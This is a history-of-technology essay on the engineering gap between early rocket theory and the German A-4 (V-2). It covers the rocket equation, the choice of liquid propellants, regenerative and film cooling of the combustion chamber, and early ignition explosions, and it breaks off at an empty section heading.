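# Engineering bottlenecks between rocket theory and working long-range rockets

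## What rocket theory had established by 1929 and what it left to build

A rocket moves by throwing part of its own mass backwards. Gunpowder rockets had flown short distances this way for centuries. The A-4, which the German army developed at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, was the first rocket able to carry a tonne of explosive to a target some 200 km away. It became better known by its propaganda name, V-2. It first flew successfully on 3 October 1942. Germany used concentration-camp prisoners to build the rockets, and from September 1944 it fired more than 3,000 of them at London, Antwerp and other cities.

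The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy (1903), in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*, derived the equation that relates a rocket's speed to the propellant it burns. In the United States, the physicist Robert Goddard (1919), in *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, calculated how heavy a rocket must be to lift instruments higher than balloons could reach. Hermann Oberth (1923), in *The Rocket into Planetary Space*, set out to prove that machines could carry people beyond the atmosphere and, with refinement, away from the Earth. His 423-page *Wege zur Raumschiffahrt* (1929), or "Ways to Spaceflight", devoted one of its four parts to design.

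The three men worked largely apart. Few people outside Russia knew Tsiolkovskiy's article during his lifetime, and Oberth learned of Goddard's work only as his own first book was going to print. The A-4 flew thirty-nine years after the equation and thirteen years after Oberth's long book.

### The rocket equation

Thrust is the force with which the escaping gas pushes the rocket forward. It equals the mass of gas leaving each second multiplied by the exhaust velocity, plus a smaller term for any difference between the gas pressure at the nozzle exit and the outside air pressure. Exhaust velocity is the speed of the gas relative to the rocket as it leaves the nozzle. Engineers usually include the pressure term in the exhaust velocity, as the university course notes *Thrust, the rocket equation, flight trajectory* do. Dividing exhaust velocity by standard gravity, 9.81 m/s², gives the specific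 impulse in seconds. An exhaust velocity of 2,000 m/s gives a specific impulse of 204 seconds, so one kilogram of propellant can supply a thrust equal to its own weight for 204 seconds.

Tsiolkovskiy's derivation takes only a few lines. In a brief instant a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass of gas, dm, at exhaust velocity c. Momentum has to balance, so the rocket gains a little speed, dv, such that m dv = c dm. The same puff of gas therefore adds more speed late in the burn, when the rocket is lighter. Summing these gains from lift-off to engine cut-off gives

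Δv = c × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where Δv is the total gain in speed, m₀ is the mass at lift-off, m₁ is the mass when the engine stops, and ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction m₀/m₁ is the mass ratio. (Some textbooks turn it upside down, and Tsiolkovskiy himself used the ratio of propellant to everything else, which is smaller by one.) The result is an ideal speed, because the sum leaves out gravity and air.

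In the formula, a rocket's ideal speed depends only on its exhaust velocity and mass ratio, not on its size or how fast it burns its propellant. Because speed grows with the logarithm of the mass ratio, doubling the speed requires squaring the ratio. With the exhaust velocity of 5,700 m/s that Tsiolkovskiy assumed, a mass ratio of 2 gives about 3,900 m/s, a ratio of 4 gives nearly enough speed to circle the Earth, and a ratio of 7 gives nearly enough to leave it. Matching the Earth's speed around the Sun requires a ratio of 194.

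Goddard used the same relation to calculate how much a rocket must weigh at the start for one pound to escape the Earth. Starting from a mountain 15,000 feet high, with an effective exhaust velocity of about 2,130 m/s, the rocket had to weigh 438 pounds. At half that exhaust velocity it had to weigh 351,000 pounds, so a mediocre engine could make an otherwise feasible rocket impractical.

### The equation applied to the A-4

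The A-4 weighed about 12,500 kg at lift-off, including 8,720 kg of propellant (3,810 kg of alcohol mixed with water and 4,910 kg of liquid oxygen). With its tanks empty it weighed 3,780 kg, so its mass ratio was 3.3. Multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.2, by an exhaust velocity near 2,000 m/s gives an ideal speed of about 2,400 m/s.

Published figures for the V-2 (A-4) differ by a few per cent, but the speed calculated from them changes little. *The A-4 Rocket*, an appendix to a British official history that drew on German sources, lists masses and an exhaust velocity that yield 2,410 m/s. *Computing the 1-D Motion of a V2 Rocket* (Marasco, 2019) gives physics students inputs that yield 2,380 m/s.

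About 1,000 kg of the empty mass was warhead. The other 2,780 kg was tanks, engine, pumps, fins, instruments and outer shell, which makes the structural mass fraction (the share of lift-off mass that is neither propellant nor payload) about 22 per cent. If those parts had weighed one tonne more, with the same propellant, the mass ratio would have fallen to 2.8 and the ideal speed would have dropped by more than 300 m/s.

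No A-4 ever reached 2,400 m/s, because gravity slowed it while its engine ran. In the limiting case Tsiolkovskiy described, a rocket whose thrust just equals its weight hangs motionless until its propellant is gone, then drops. The A-4's thrust at take-off, 25 tons, was about twice its weight, so at first about half the thrust went to holding the rocket up. If it had climbed straight up for a full burn of 65 seconds, it would have lost about 640 m/s to gravity. But it leaned over as it climbed, and only the part of gravity that acts along the flight path slows a rocket. *The A-4 Rocket* gives four seconds of vertical flight and a tilt of 49 degrees from the vertical after 54 seconds. If the tilt grew steadily, the loss comes to about 540 m/s, which leaves about 1,860 m/s.

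Air resistance adds to the loss from gravity, and reducing one loss tends to increase the other. A rocket that climbs slowly uses too much propellant holding itself up, while one that climbs fast through the dense lower air meets resistance that grows with roughly the square of its speed. Goddard saw that there must be a best speed for each height, but that finding it exactly was an unsolved problem in the calculus of variations. He instead divided the ascent into intervals, treated gravity, air resistance and acceleration as constant within each, and looked for the acceleration that needed the least starting mass.

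The air thins quickly with altitude. In Marasco's table, its density at 30 km, roughly where the A-4's engine stopped, is one sixty-seventh of its density at the ground. The British appendix gives the A-4's top speed as 3,600 miles per hour, or 1,600 m/s, so drag and lesser losses such as unburnt propellant reduced its speed by about 250 m/s. On the flight of 3 October 1942 the engine ran for only 57.8 seconds, and *Technical Data on the Development of the A4 V-2* (Schulze, 1965) records a speed of 1,500 m/s at cut-off.

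That speed determines the range. Over flat ground without air, a body launched at 45 degrees travels a distance equal to the square of its speed divided by gravitational acceleration, which for 1,500 m/s is 230 km. Because range depends on the square of the speed, losing a tenth of the speed shortens the range by about a fifth. The estimate is rough because the A-4 began its free flight some 30 km up and 25 km from the launch site, which added distance, while air slowed it on the way down. Schulze gives 190 km for the October flight. A rocket at 1,500 m/s on the best path should have gone somewhat further, so either the path was not the best one or the recorded speed is a little high.

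### Why the theorists chose liquids

Tsiolkovskiy calculated that burning hydrogen in oxygen releases 3,825 kilocalories per kilogram of water formed, and he knew of no chemical combination that gave more. He got his exhaust velocity of 5,700 m/s by assuming that all of this heat became motion. The best powder Goddard tested held about 1,240 kilocalories per kilogram, enough for 3,200 m/s on the same generous assumption.

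Goddard nevertheless chose powder. In his 1919 paper, he calls smokeless powder the ideal substance and discusses hydrogen and oxygen only in a note at the end, where he calculates that they would cut his 438 pounds to 43.5 but mentions "difficulties of application". Launius and Coopersmith (2025), in *The origins of liquid-fueled rockets*, present the paper as an argument for liquid fuel alone, which its text does not support. Their account of what Goddard did next is better supported. He turned to liquids, and on 16 March 1926 he launched a rocket that burned gasoline with liquid oxygen. It flew for 2.5 seconds, rose 12 metres and landed 56 metres away.

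Liquid propellants could also make a rocket lighter. In a simple powder rocket, the casing that stores the powder is also the chamber in which it burns, so all of it must withstand the pressure. The strong steel chamber in Goddard's early tests weighed 120 times as much as the charge it fired. He proposed to avoid this by feeding cartridges into one small chamber, as a machine gun does. Liquids can flow from large, thin-walled tanks into a small, strong chamber, and Tsiolkovskiy pointed out that such tanks need not be massive. In a pressure-fed engine, compressed gas pushes the propellants out of the tanks, so the tanks must hold that pressure and the saving is only partial. A pump-fed engine draws on tanks at low pressure. According to McCutcheon (2020), in *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, this let the A-4's designers use a much lighter aluminium-magnesium alloy for the tanks.

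Oberth compared powder and liquid propellants in an addendum of May 1923, which Kehr (2025) reprints in *Oberth's Appreciation of Goddard's Rocket Inventions*. He conceded that Goddard's powder cartridges were without doubt more suitable for a small instrument-carrying rocket. He preferred liquids because the powder rocket had less potential to be developed into the large machines he had in mind.

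Hydrogen was hard to use because it boils at −253 °C and is so light, even as a liquid, that it needs very large tanks. Oberth also recommended alcohol, which is liquid at room temperature. The A-4 burned a mixture of three parts alcohol to one part water with liquid oxygen, which boils at −183 °C. This gave a lower exhaust velocity than hydrogen would have. At Tsiolkovskiy's figure of 5,700 m/s for hydrogen, a rocket with the A-4's mass ratio would have had an ideal speed of 6,800 m/s.

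### From tank to nozzle

The A-4 carried its alcohol and oxygen in separate light tanks. The turbopump below them was a pair of pumps driven by a steam turbine. The steam came from concentrated hydrogen peroxide, which breaks down violently when it meets a permanganate salt. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *German V-2*, the pumps moved 58 kg of alcohol and 72 kg of oxygen every second. To force the propellants into the combustion chamber, the pumps had to raise them above its pressure of about 15 atmospheres. The oxygen left its pump at 17 atmospheres and the alcohol at 23.

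The alcohol needed the larger margin because it took a longer route before it burned. It ran through a jacket around the chamber and carried heat away from the wall, which is called regenerative cooling. Some of it also seeped through small holes and formed a thin protective layer along the inner surface, which is called film cooling. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 Rocket* gives the temperature inside as about 4,800 °F (2,650 °C), hot enough to melt steel.

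The injector, at the top of the chamber, sprayed in fuel and oxidizer and mixed them. In the A-4 it consisted of eighteen cups, which broke the liquids into fine droplets. The burning gas then passed through a narrow throat and expanded through the flared nozzle, cooling and speeding up. With a propellant flow of 130 kg per second and an exhaust speed of 2,000 m/s, the thrust comes to 260,000 newtons, enough to hold up 26 tonnes and close to the 25 tons that the Germans listed.

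Four graphite jet vanes, small rudders in the exhaust, steered the A-4 even when it was moving too slowly for its fins to work. Gyroscopes sensed when the rocket leaned or turned, and motors moved the vanes to correct it. This attitude control kept the rocket pointing the right way. Guidance is the separate task of bringing it to the position and speed from which it will coast to the target. For the A-4, that mostly meant stopping the engine at the right moment, either by radio from the ground or with an integrating accelerometer, an onboard instrument that adds up acceleration over time to give speed.

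The army's engineers, led by Wernher von Braun, developed four smaller rockets on the way to this one. The sizes below come from Schulze and McCutcheon, and thrust is given as the mass it could hold up.

| Rocket | Years | Length and diameter | Lift-off mass | Thrust | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | 1932–33 | 1.4 m × 0.3 m | 150 kg | 0.3 t | Tests of engine and control |
| A-2 | 1934 | 1.7 m × 0.3 m | 180 kg | 0.3 t | The same, with the stabilizing gyroscope moved from the nose to the middle |
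| A-3 | 1936–37 | 6.7 m × 0.7 m | 750 kg | 1.5 t | Tests of steering |
| A-5 | 1938–42 | 7.4 m × 0.8 m | 800 kg | 1.5 t | Tests of guidance, jet vanes and recovery by parachute |
| A-4 | 1942–45 | 14.3 m × 1.65 m | 12,500 kg | 25 t | Weapon with a one-tonne warhead |

The A-5 came before the A-4 because the team had already reserved the number 4 for the big rocket when trouble with the A-3 meant they needed another test vehicle. (McCutcheon lists a shorter and heavier A-5, 5.8 m and 900 kg.) Thrust rose about seventeenfold in a single step from the A-5 to the A-4.

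### What a theory can supply

The three theorists disagreed about how much work remained. Tsiolkovskiy wrote that the problem needed "a thousand times more work" than he had put into it. Oberth wanted only to show that such machines were possible. He had found no insurmountable difficulty, but he expected some questions to take years of experiment. Goddard was the most confident. He held that his theory and experiments "together settle all points that could seriously be questioned", so only some preliminary experiments remained before construction.

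Who was right depends on how far theorists had got with each problem. They may have failed to notice it. They may have named a remedy, telling a builder what sort of thing to try but not its dimensions, materials or flow rates. Or they may have specified the remedy well enough that a competent workshop could have built it from the published account and expected it to work after ordinary adjustment.

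Goddard's 1919 paper describes a tested nozzle and an unfinished reloading mechanism. He specified smooth, tapered nozzles, fired them in air and in a vacuum, and found that they converted up to 64 per cent of the powder's heat into motion, against 2 per cent for an ordinary rocket. Anyone could repeat that work, at least with small charges of powder. In his 1916 manuscript, he judged the reloading mechanism "self-evidently operative" and saw no need for experiments. By the end of the war he had an apparatus that fired a few cartridges, but in the notes he added for publication in 1919, he listed the work still remaining as adapting it to carry the large proportion of propellant on which his whole calculation depended.

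In between are remedies that theorists named but did not develop. Tsiolkovskiy put a jacket of circulating liquid around his rocket's tube, suggested a few linings for it, and declined to take the matter further. Much of the early literature treats remedies this way, and its writers were often more interested in other subjects. The English translation of Hermann Noordung's *The Problem of Space Travel* (1929) has about twenty pages on rocket construction, including other people's proposals, and about fifty on a space station.

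The test applies to what the theorists published, not to what they knew or what the builders had read. Von Braun ordered Oberth's first book as a schoolboy, but a remedy that Tsiolkovskiy named in 1903 may never have reached a German workshop. Oberth admitted to holding back some of his better technical solutions because no patent protected them, so he may have had designs for devices that his 1923 book leaves out.

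## Cooling the combustion chamber

The gas in the A-4's combustion chamber reached about 2,650 °C, far above the melting point of ordinary steel (near 1,500 °C), and the engine had to run for about a minute. Tsiolkovskiy recognized this problem in 1903 and returned to it in 1914, 1926 and 1927, in papers that a Moscow publisher collected after his death as *Works on Rocket Technology* (1947).

### What the theorists proposed

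In his 1903 design, Tsiolkovsky surrounded the "explosion tube", his name for the chamber and nozzle together, with a jacket of fast-moving liquid metal. By 1914 he had realized that the rocket's liquid oxygen could serve as a coolant, and he placed it around part of the tube. In 1926 he proposed using the oxygen that boiled off to feed the piston engine driving the fuel pumps. His 1927 design put the tube inside the fuel tank and the fuel tank inside the oxygen tank, so that the fuel would cool the tube and the oxygen would cool the fuel.

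His remarks on materials were sensible too. He rejected tungsten, which melts above 3,000 °C, as rare, expensive and hard to work, and settled for steel. Welding gave him reason to think cooled steel would survive. An acetylene flame burns hotter than he expected his rocket to burn, yet it does not melt iron that has cold water on its other side. For the first experiments he preferred liquid air to pure oxygen, because its nitrogen would keep the temperature down. The A-4's builders adopted similar methods. They surrounded a steel chamber with fuel and used water to keep the temperature down.

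But nobody could have built a cooled engine from what Tsiolkovskiy wrote. His 1927 discussion of cooling gives no figures for how much heat enters the wall each second or how fast the coolant must flow past it. A tube sitting in a tank is also a poor arrangement, because still liquid boils against very hot metal and leaves a layer of vapour, which carries heat away far more slowly than liquid does. He expected some of the tube to burn whatever he did, and made the wall thicker at that point. He wrote that experiments would have to guide the builder, because nothing in his theory was certain to be "absolutely correct".

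Goddard had little reason to worry about heat in the powder tests he reported in 1919. His steel chamber was so heavy that even if it had absorbed all the heat in the charge, it would have warmed by only about 90 °C. Heat would have been more of a concern in the repeating rocket he had in mind, which would have fired one charge after another in the same light chamber.

Oberth's 1923 book included a rocket stage that burned alcohol mixed with water, which gives a cooler flame than alcohol alone. Winter (1983), in *Prelude to the Space Age*, a history of the amateur rocket societies, judges that Oberth's book and its successors offered "only theories and broad possibilities". If that holds for cooling, Oberth too had proposed a remedy but left the practical engineering to be done.

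### How heat reaches the wall

Heat flux is the rate at which heat enters each square metre of wall. It is roughly the difference in temperature between gas and wall, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on how the gas is flowing. For turbulent flow, engineers found by experiment with pipes that

h ∝ G^0.8 / D^0.2

where h is the coefficient, G is the mass of gas passing each second through each square metre of the passage, and D is the width of the passage. Higher chamber pressure packs more gas into the same space without much changing its speed, so G rises in step with pressure. Doubling the pressure raises the heat flux by about 74 per cent. Tsiolkovskiy's 1926 design ran at up to 100 atmospheres, against about 15 in the A-4, and the heat flux would have been more than four times as great. (In 1914 he had assumed 5,000 atmospheres.)

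All the gas passes through the throat, the narrowest point, so G is highest there. Where the passage is twice as wide as the throat, the heat flux is less than a third as high. The gas cools a little before it reaches the throat, but this hardly helps because friction at the wall slows the gas and heats it up again. Tsiolkovskiy expected the worst damage at the start of the tube, where the propellants mixed. His tube was a plain widening cone, so its start was also its narrowest point. A builder who applied his advice to a chamber with a separate throat would have protected the end where the propellants mixed instead of the throat.

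For an engine with the A-4's thrust and pressure, the rule gives roughly 5 million watts per square metre at the throat, about sixty times what an electric hotplate delivers. Bare steel 3 mm thick would start to melt there in about five seconds. A thicker wall would last longer without cooling, but in a cooled engine it makes the inner face hotter, because the heat must cross more metal to reach the coolant. At this rate of heating, the temperature difference across 3 mm of steel is nearly 400 °C, compared with less than 100 °C across the same thickness of aluminium alloy.

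Larger engines usually have less heat for each kilogram of fuel to carry away. If all the engine's dimensions grow together, the heat per kilogram stays about the same or falls slightly, because wall area and propellant flow both increase with the square of the width. In practice the reduction is larger. Droplets need a certain time to burn whatever the engine's size, so a large chamber need not be much longer than a small one and has less wall for each kilogram of fuel. However, a wide thin shell buckles more easily than a narrow one. The coolant also has to cover more surface evenly, because one dry patch is enough to burn a hole.

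### Water jackets and curtains of fuel

Early builders ran their motors without heat protection or used heat-resistant linings, but neither approach worked for long. In 1938 the American Rocket Society's small motors were still overheating after seconds of firing, and some exploded, according to Air & Space's *Jimmy Wyld, the Young Genius Who Jump-Started the U.S. Rocket Business*.

The amateur society in Berlin, which von Braun joined in 1930, cooled its motors with a jacket of water. Water is an excellent coolant, since a kilogram absorbs about 2.6 million joules as it warms from room temperature and boils away. But it adds nothing to the thrust, and a longer burn needs more of it. The A-4's engine could plausibly have shed 10 million watts into its coolant for a minute. Absorbing that heat by boiling water would have required about 230 kg of water, nearly a quarter of the weight of the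 rocket's warhead.

Cooling the engine with the rocket's own propellant avoids this dead weight. Air & Space reports that Goddard tested such a motor in 1923 and then abandoned the idea. He switched to what he called curtain cooling, in which some of the gasoline entered along the inside of the chamber wall and shielded it from the flame. This was essentially what is now called film cooling. The method did little for other rocket builders because Goddard guarded his results and the American Rocket Society knew nothing of them.

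The engineer Eugen Sänger began testing motors in Vienna in 1933. He wanted to build a rocket bomber, but the Austrian Defence Ministry turned it down in February 1934 because it believed liquid-fuel engines would always be too explosive to use. CriticalPast's descriptions of archive film list a drawing of his second motor, from 1933, which he cooled with high-pressure liquid oxygen. They also list the first firing of his third motor, on 15 March 1934, which Sänger set off from the workshop doorway with a long pole.

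According to the New Mexico Museum of Space History's *Eugen Sänger*, by 1935 Sänger had perfected an engine cooled by its own fuel, and it eventually reached 10,000 feet per second. If that figure is the exhaust velocity, it is about 3,000 m/s, roughly 50% higher than the A-4's. The museum's account probably treats several cooling arrangements as one. *The development of regeneratively cooled liquid fuel engines in Austria and Germany* (Engel and Sänger-Bredt, 1968) lists two methods under his name, "external forced cooling" and "coupled regenerative cooling with vapour", and his 1933 design used the oxidizer as the coolant instead of the fuel. Irene Sänger-Bredt, his widow and former collaborator, knew the engines well but was not a neutral judge of who came first. Sänger's motors were also small, while the A-4 needed an engine with 25 tons of thrust.

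James Wyld, a young mechanical engineer in the American Rocket Society, had learned German and French to read the European literature. In the winter of 1935–36, he thought of using the fuel as coolant. He calculated the heat flow before building the motor, which weighed about two pounds, on a small lathe in his New York apartment. Its alcohol fuel flowed through a cooling jacket before burning with liquid oxygen. This cooling is called "regenerative" because the fuel carries the heat it absorbs back into the combustion chamber.

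On 10 December 1938, Wyld's motor produced 90 pounds of thrust for about 13 seconds. Wyld wrote to a friend that nobody could have told afterwards that it had been fired. He had trouble finding steady work and did not run it again until 1941, when it produced 135 pounds for 45 seconds. The second test is better evidence that the cooling worked, because bare steel can survive a few seconds by absorbing heat, but after 45 seconds the coolant must be carrying the heat away.

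### Von Braun's dissertation

The German army had a fuel-cooled engine four years before Wyld's test but did not disclose it. Von Braun described the engine in the doctoral dissertation he completed in July 1934, which stayed secret until 1960. *Wernher Von Braun's Pioneering Work in Modelling and Testing Liquid-Propellant Rockets* (Zaganescu, Zaganescu and Gheorghe, 2022) describes the dissertation's experiments and quotes its argument about cooling.

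Von Braun wanted a chamber of light metal to save weight. Aluminium melts at about 660 °C, so an aluminium wall could not withstand the flame by heat resistance alone. He therefore treated cooling as a problem of "heat dissipation" rather than a "ceramic problem", a search for materials that could take more heat. If heat leaves the wall as fast as it arrives, the wall stays well below the temperature of the gas, and its melting point matters less than how well it conducts heat. Aluminium alloy conducts heat several times better than steel, so it can be a good material for a rocket engine despite its low melting point.

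Tsiolkovskiy had seen part of this in his example of the welder's flame, and von Braun added measurements. On the army's test stand at Kummersdorf, south of Berlin, he ran water through the jacket of an experimental chamber and recorded its flow rate and its rise in temperature. Multiplying the two by the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree gives the heat passing through the wall each second. He used the result to work out the engine's efficiency, but a designer also needs it to decide whether the fuel can cool the chamber. The temperature of the gas was harder to measure. Thermocouples were useless above about 1,000 K in runs of 10 to 20 seconds, so he determined the temperature at the nozzle exit from the radiation the gas gave off, and inside the chamber from the light it absorbed.

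Other fuels held more energy or cost less, but he chose ethyl alcohol because it mixes with water in any proportion, so he could change the flame temperature between tests by changing the amount of water. The choice also came partly from his earlier work. According to the German-language aviation site aviatik.info, he had already worked with liquid oxygen and diluted alcohol at the Berlin society's rocket field before he joined the army. He also supplied more fuel than the oxygen could burn, so that unburned alcohol would help cool the chamber wall from inside.

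A jacket of water served well enough on the test stand. For a rocket that had to fly, von Braun replaced the water with the fuel, and the first such chamber, type 1B, buckled. The reason is built into regenerative cooling. Fuel that has passed through the jacket must still force its way into the chamber, so the pressure in the jacket has to be higher than the pressure inside, and it squeezes the inner wall inwards. (A caption in the article by Zaganescu and colleagues blames the pressure of cooling water, while their text blames alcohol from the tank. A pressure test with water would account for both.)

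To help the chamber withstand outside pressure, von Braun made it narrower, used stronger alloys and thickened the wall from 3 mm to 3.5 mm. A long tube's resistance to outside pressure rises with the cube of the ratio of wall thickness to diameter, so the extra half-millimetre alone increased this resistance by nearly 60 per cent. The thicker wall made the inner face slightly hotter, but aluminium conducts heat well enough that this didn't matter much. The A-2 used the resulting design, type 2B, and two of these rockets flew successfully in the winter of 1934.

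Published theory had not predicted that a cooled chamber might collapse inwards, and the danger persisted after 1B. *BMW Rocket-Engine Development* (Singelmann and Mueller, 1948), a report by two engineers on their wartime work for the German engine maker, advises against shutting propellant valves too quickly because the resulting pressure surge could crush the walls of the cooling jacket.

Larger engines then used fuel cooling too. In 1945 von Braun told Allied interrogators that his team had developed a take-off rocket for heavily loaded aircraft in 1937 and 1938. Gollin records in *Rockets and Guided Missiles* that it produced one tonne of thrust for 45 seconds and that alcohol cooled its chamber. The air force rejected it because its oxygen boiled away while the aircraft waited to take off.

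### Jacket and film in the A-4

Even so, the step to 25 tons brought serious cooling difficulties in the summer of 1939, according to Breit and Winter (2024) in *Moritz Pöhlmann (1881-1964)*. Walter Thiel, who led the engine work, had raised the chamber pressure and improved the mixing of the propellants. Both changes improved the engine but also made the chamber wall hotter.

In the engine that flew, six pipes carried the alcohol to the lower end of the nozzle, where it entered the space between the inner and outer walls. It flowed upwards, reaching the throat while still fairly cool, then passed around the chamber and collected at the top, where the main fuel valve released it to the injectors. McCutcheon describes both walls as welded steel pressings with no exotic materials. A steel inner face ran hotter than the light metal of the A-2 would have at the same heat flux, but steel stays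 strong at temperatures where aluminium has lost nearly all its strength.

Four ring-shaped channels at different heights carried a small part of the alcohol past the injectors to rows of small holes in the inner wall. The alcohol formed a film on the wall that lasted until the gas stream wore it away, and the next ring then renewed it. If such a film lowers the temperature next to the wall from 2,650 °C to 1,500 °C, and the wall is at 500 °C, the heat flux falls by more than half.

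In his memoir, Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge of the rocket programme, credited Moritz Pöhlmann with inventing this film cooling, and Breit and Winter cite other sources that agree. Pöhlmann was a refrigeration specialist who joined the army's engine group in 1939. The credit is believable because Dornberger had no obvious reason to flatter him. The army removed Pöhlmann from Peenemünde in 1943, a military court convicted him the next year, and after the war he became a fierce opponent of von Braun.

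Others had thought of film cooling before Pöhlmann. Goddard had cooled the chamber wall with a curtain of gasoline, and von Braun was using surplus fuel to cool the wall from inside in 1934. Singelmann and Mueller date a proposal to spray the wall with fuel to early that year but don't say whose it was. Pöhlmann's achievement was to make film cooling work in the large engine, which needed it most.

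McCutcheon estimates that about 3 per cent of the fuel, or 1.7 kg per second, seeped through the holes. Other accounts give about 10 per cent. The lower figure seems more accurate for the finished engine. The higher one probably applies to an earlier version that injected the alcohol in jets, before the engineers found that they could use less by letting it ooze out.

BMW's small engines, which burned nitric acid with an amine fuel, needed a far larger share of their fuel for film cooling than the A-4 did. One of them used 3.2 parts of acid to one part of fuel overall, but 5.35 to one in the core of the flame, so about 40 per cent of the fuel went into the film. Its inner wall was aluminium alloy and its fuel contained no water, which helps explain the difference.

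In Singelmann and Mueller's film-cooled chambers, some of the fuel broke down into a crust of carbon 0.13 to 0.25 mm thick, with liquid fuel flowing over it and vapour over the liquid. When the crust grew too thick, it peeled off and a new one formed. Film cooling let them replace steel with aluminium alloy, which made one type of engine 30 per cent lighter and cut the time needed to make it by about 80 per cent. It ran more than 1,500 times, for up to four minutes at a stretch. They admit that their early figures for fuel consumption were open to question, but say they later checked them against the contents of the tanks. The A-4 burned diluted alcohol, which leaves less soot than their fuel did, so its film cooling must have depended more on the liquid and the vapour.

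### What the alcohol could absorb

The A-4 pumped 58 kg of diluted alcohol through its jacket every second. Warming a kilogram of the mixture by one degree takes about 3,000 joules. If it entered at 20 °C and left at 100 °C, it carried off

58 × 3,000 × 80 ≈ 14 million watts.

At the pressure in the jacket, the coolant would not have boiled until about 180 °C, so it could have absorbed about 28 million watts while remaining liquid. Combustion released far more heat, around 900 million watts, but the coolant had to remove only the heat that reached the wall. The inner surface of a chamber about a metre across, including its nozzle, is perhaps 4 square metres, so 14 million watts averages 3.5 million watts per square metre. Most of the surface received less than this average, while the throat, by the pipe rule, received more.

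The alcohol in the cooling jacket could probably absorb the total heat, but parts of the wall could still overheat. Where the heat flux is high enough, alcohol boils against the metal even though the rest of the stream is still cool, the vapour insulates the wall, and the steel burns through. Adding more coolant everywhere is a wasteful way to protect one strip of wall. The film, at 3 per cent of the fuel, could absorb only 2 or 3 million watts by warming and evaporating, much less than the jacket, but it could do so where the wall was in danger of burning through. Its flow of 1.7 kg per second was 1.3 per cent of all the propellant, so even if the film had added nothing to the thrust, the loss would have been only about 1.3 per cent.

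### What the water cost

The surplus alcohol and the water mixed into the fuel protected the whole engine by cooling the flame. According to von Braun's figures, reported by Gollin, complete combustion needed 0.64 kg of diluted alcohol per kilogram of oxygen, but the A-4 used 0.85 kg, so about a quarter of the alcohol had no oxygen to burn with. The flow rates given by the Aircraft Engine Historical Society imply 0.81 kg, and McCutcheon's mixture ratio implies 0.88 kg. All three figures are higher than complete combustion required.

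The loss of exhaust velocity from adding water to the alcohol can be estimated from the energy in the propellants. Pure alcohol and oxygen, burned completely, release about 8.7 million joules per kilogram of propellant. With one part of water to three of alcohol, and allowing for the heat needed to evaporate the water, the figure drops to about 7.6 million. Exhaust velocity is proportional to the square root of energy, so the water reduced it by at most about 6 per cent. The true loss was smaller, perhaps half that, because a hotter flame loses more of its energy to breaking up combustion products.

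A loss of 3 to 6 per cent takes roughly 75 to 150 m/s off the A-4's ideal speed of 2,400 m/s. Gravity and air resistance would have slowed the rocket by about the same amount either way, so nearly all of the loss came off the 1,500 m/s it actually reached, cutting its range by roughly a tenth to a fifth. The water slightly offset this by making the fuel about 8 per cent denser, so a tank of the same size held a greater mass of fuel.

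## Mixing and burning the propellants in a large engine

The A-4's designers diluted the alcohol with water to protect the engine, accepting a lower exhaust velocity. Poor burning also lowers exhaust velocity, but without this benefit. If a tenth of the energy that should heat the gas is never released, exhaust velocity falls by about 5 per cent, roughly as much as it does from adding the water.

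Tsiolkovskiy's figure of 5,700 m/s for hydrogen made no allowance for such a loss. According to NASA, the theorists of his period concentrated on finding the propellants that contained the most heat. The engine determined how quickly and completely that heat was released, and his conical tube had no separate chamber for the propellants to burn in before the gas accelerated towards the exit. Tsiolkovskiy did recognize the need for experiments, and his 1927 paper proposes procedures for them and discusses the tube's dimensions, the flow of fuel and the efficiency.

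Goddard had measured an efficiency of 64 per cent, but he used smokeless powder, each grain of which already contains the oxygen it needs to burn. A builder could therefore learn little from his result about how well two separate liquids would burn.

### Five milliseconds

Alcohol burns only as a vapour. The injector has to break the liquid propellants into droplets, and the droplets have to evaporate. The two vapours then have to mix in the right proportions and catch fire from the gas already burning around them. Evaporation is usually the slowest step, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

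The time available can be worked out from measurements that British investigators made on captured A-4s. Perring (1945), in *The Mechanism of the German Rocket Bomb (“V2”)*, gives a chamber 0.95 m across and a flow of 125 kg per second. A sphere of that width, at 15 atmospheres, holds only about 0.65 kg of hot gas. The engine therefore replaced the whole contents of its chamber every five milliseconds or so. (Perring put the pressure at 20 atmospheres, which would give nearly seven milliseconds, but he inferred it from the nozzle's shape by assuming that the gas left at atmospheric pressure. The German figure is probably the better one.)

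The time a fuel droplet takes to burn grows with the square of its diameter. In ordinary air, a burning alcohol droplet a twentieth of a millimetre across lasts about 3 milliseconds, and one twice as wide lasts about 12. Both would burn faster in a rocket chamber, but the wider one would still take about four times as long. So a modest change in droplet size can determine whether the fuel burns inside the engine or after leaving it.

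### The A-1 explosion

Starting the engine is harder than running it in one respect, because there is no hot gas yet to light the spray. The engine of von Braun's first rocket, the A-1, produced 300 kg of thrust and needed about 2 kg of propellant a second. In steady running, its chamber would have held perhaps 10 grams at any moment. If the propellants flow for half a second before they light, up to a kilogram can collect in and around the chamber, a hundred times as much. A kilogram of alcohol and oxygen releases nearly twice the energy of a kilogram of TNT, and when it all burns at once, the gas cannot escape through the throat fast enough.

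Delayed ignition destroyed the A-1. Schulze records that it set off an explosive mixture that had built up in the chamber "within 1/2 second". The half-second is an upper limit on the delay, not a measurement of it, because von Braun's own account, which Zak quotes, says the rocket burst "within half a second of firing".

The sources disagree about what exploded and when. Schulze describes a static test of the A-1 on 21 December 1932, with the rocket held down. McCutcheon gives the same date but has the rocket blowing up on the launch pad at its first launch attempt. Weebau's *Aggregate-1 (A-1)* describes a bare engine exploding on a test bench that evening, under floodlights, with von Braun and Dornberger watching. Zak argues that the complete A-1 blew up in a static test, probably in the second half of 1933, because von Braun said it took six months to build. Von Braun started work at Kummersdorf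 only on 1 November 1932, so Zak's objection to the December date looks right. Most likely, an engine exploded in 1932 and a rocket in 1933, and later writers merged the two events. The launch attempt has the weakest support, since Schulze, whom McCutcheon lists as a source, says the A-1 never got that far.

Either way, engineers learned to light a small flow first. In the A-4, alcohol and oxygen ran down from the tanks under gravity onto a spinning igniter, and the turbopump supplied the full flow only after they were burning. At full flow, a half-second delay in ignition would have put more than 60 kg of propellant into the chamber. The procedure reduced the danger but did not remove it. Schulze lists an A-4 that exploded on its launcher during ignition on 7 January 1943, three months after the first successful flight.

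### Thiel's chamber

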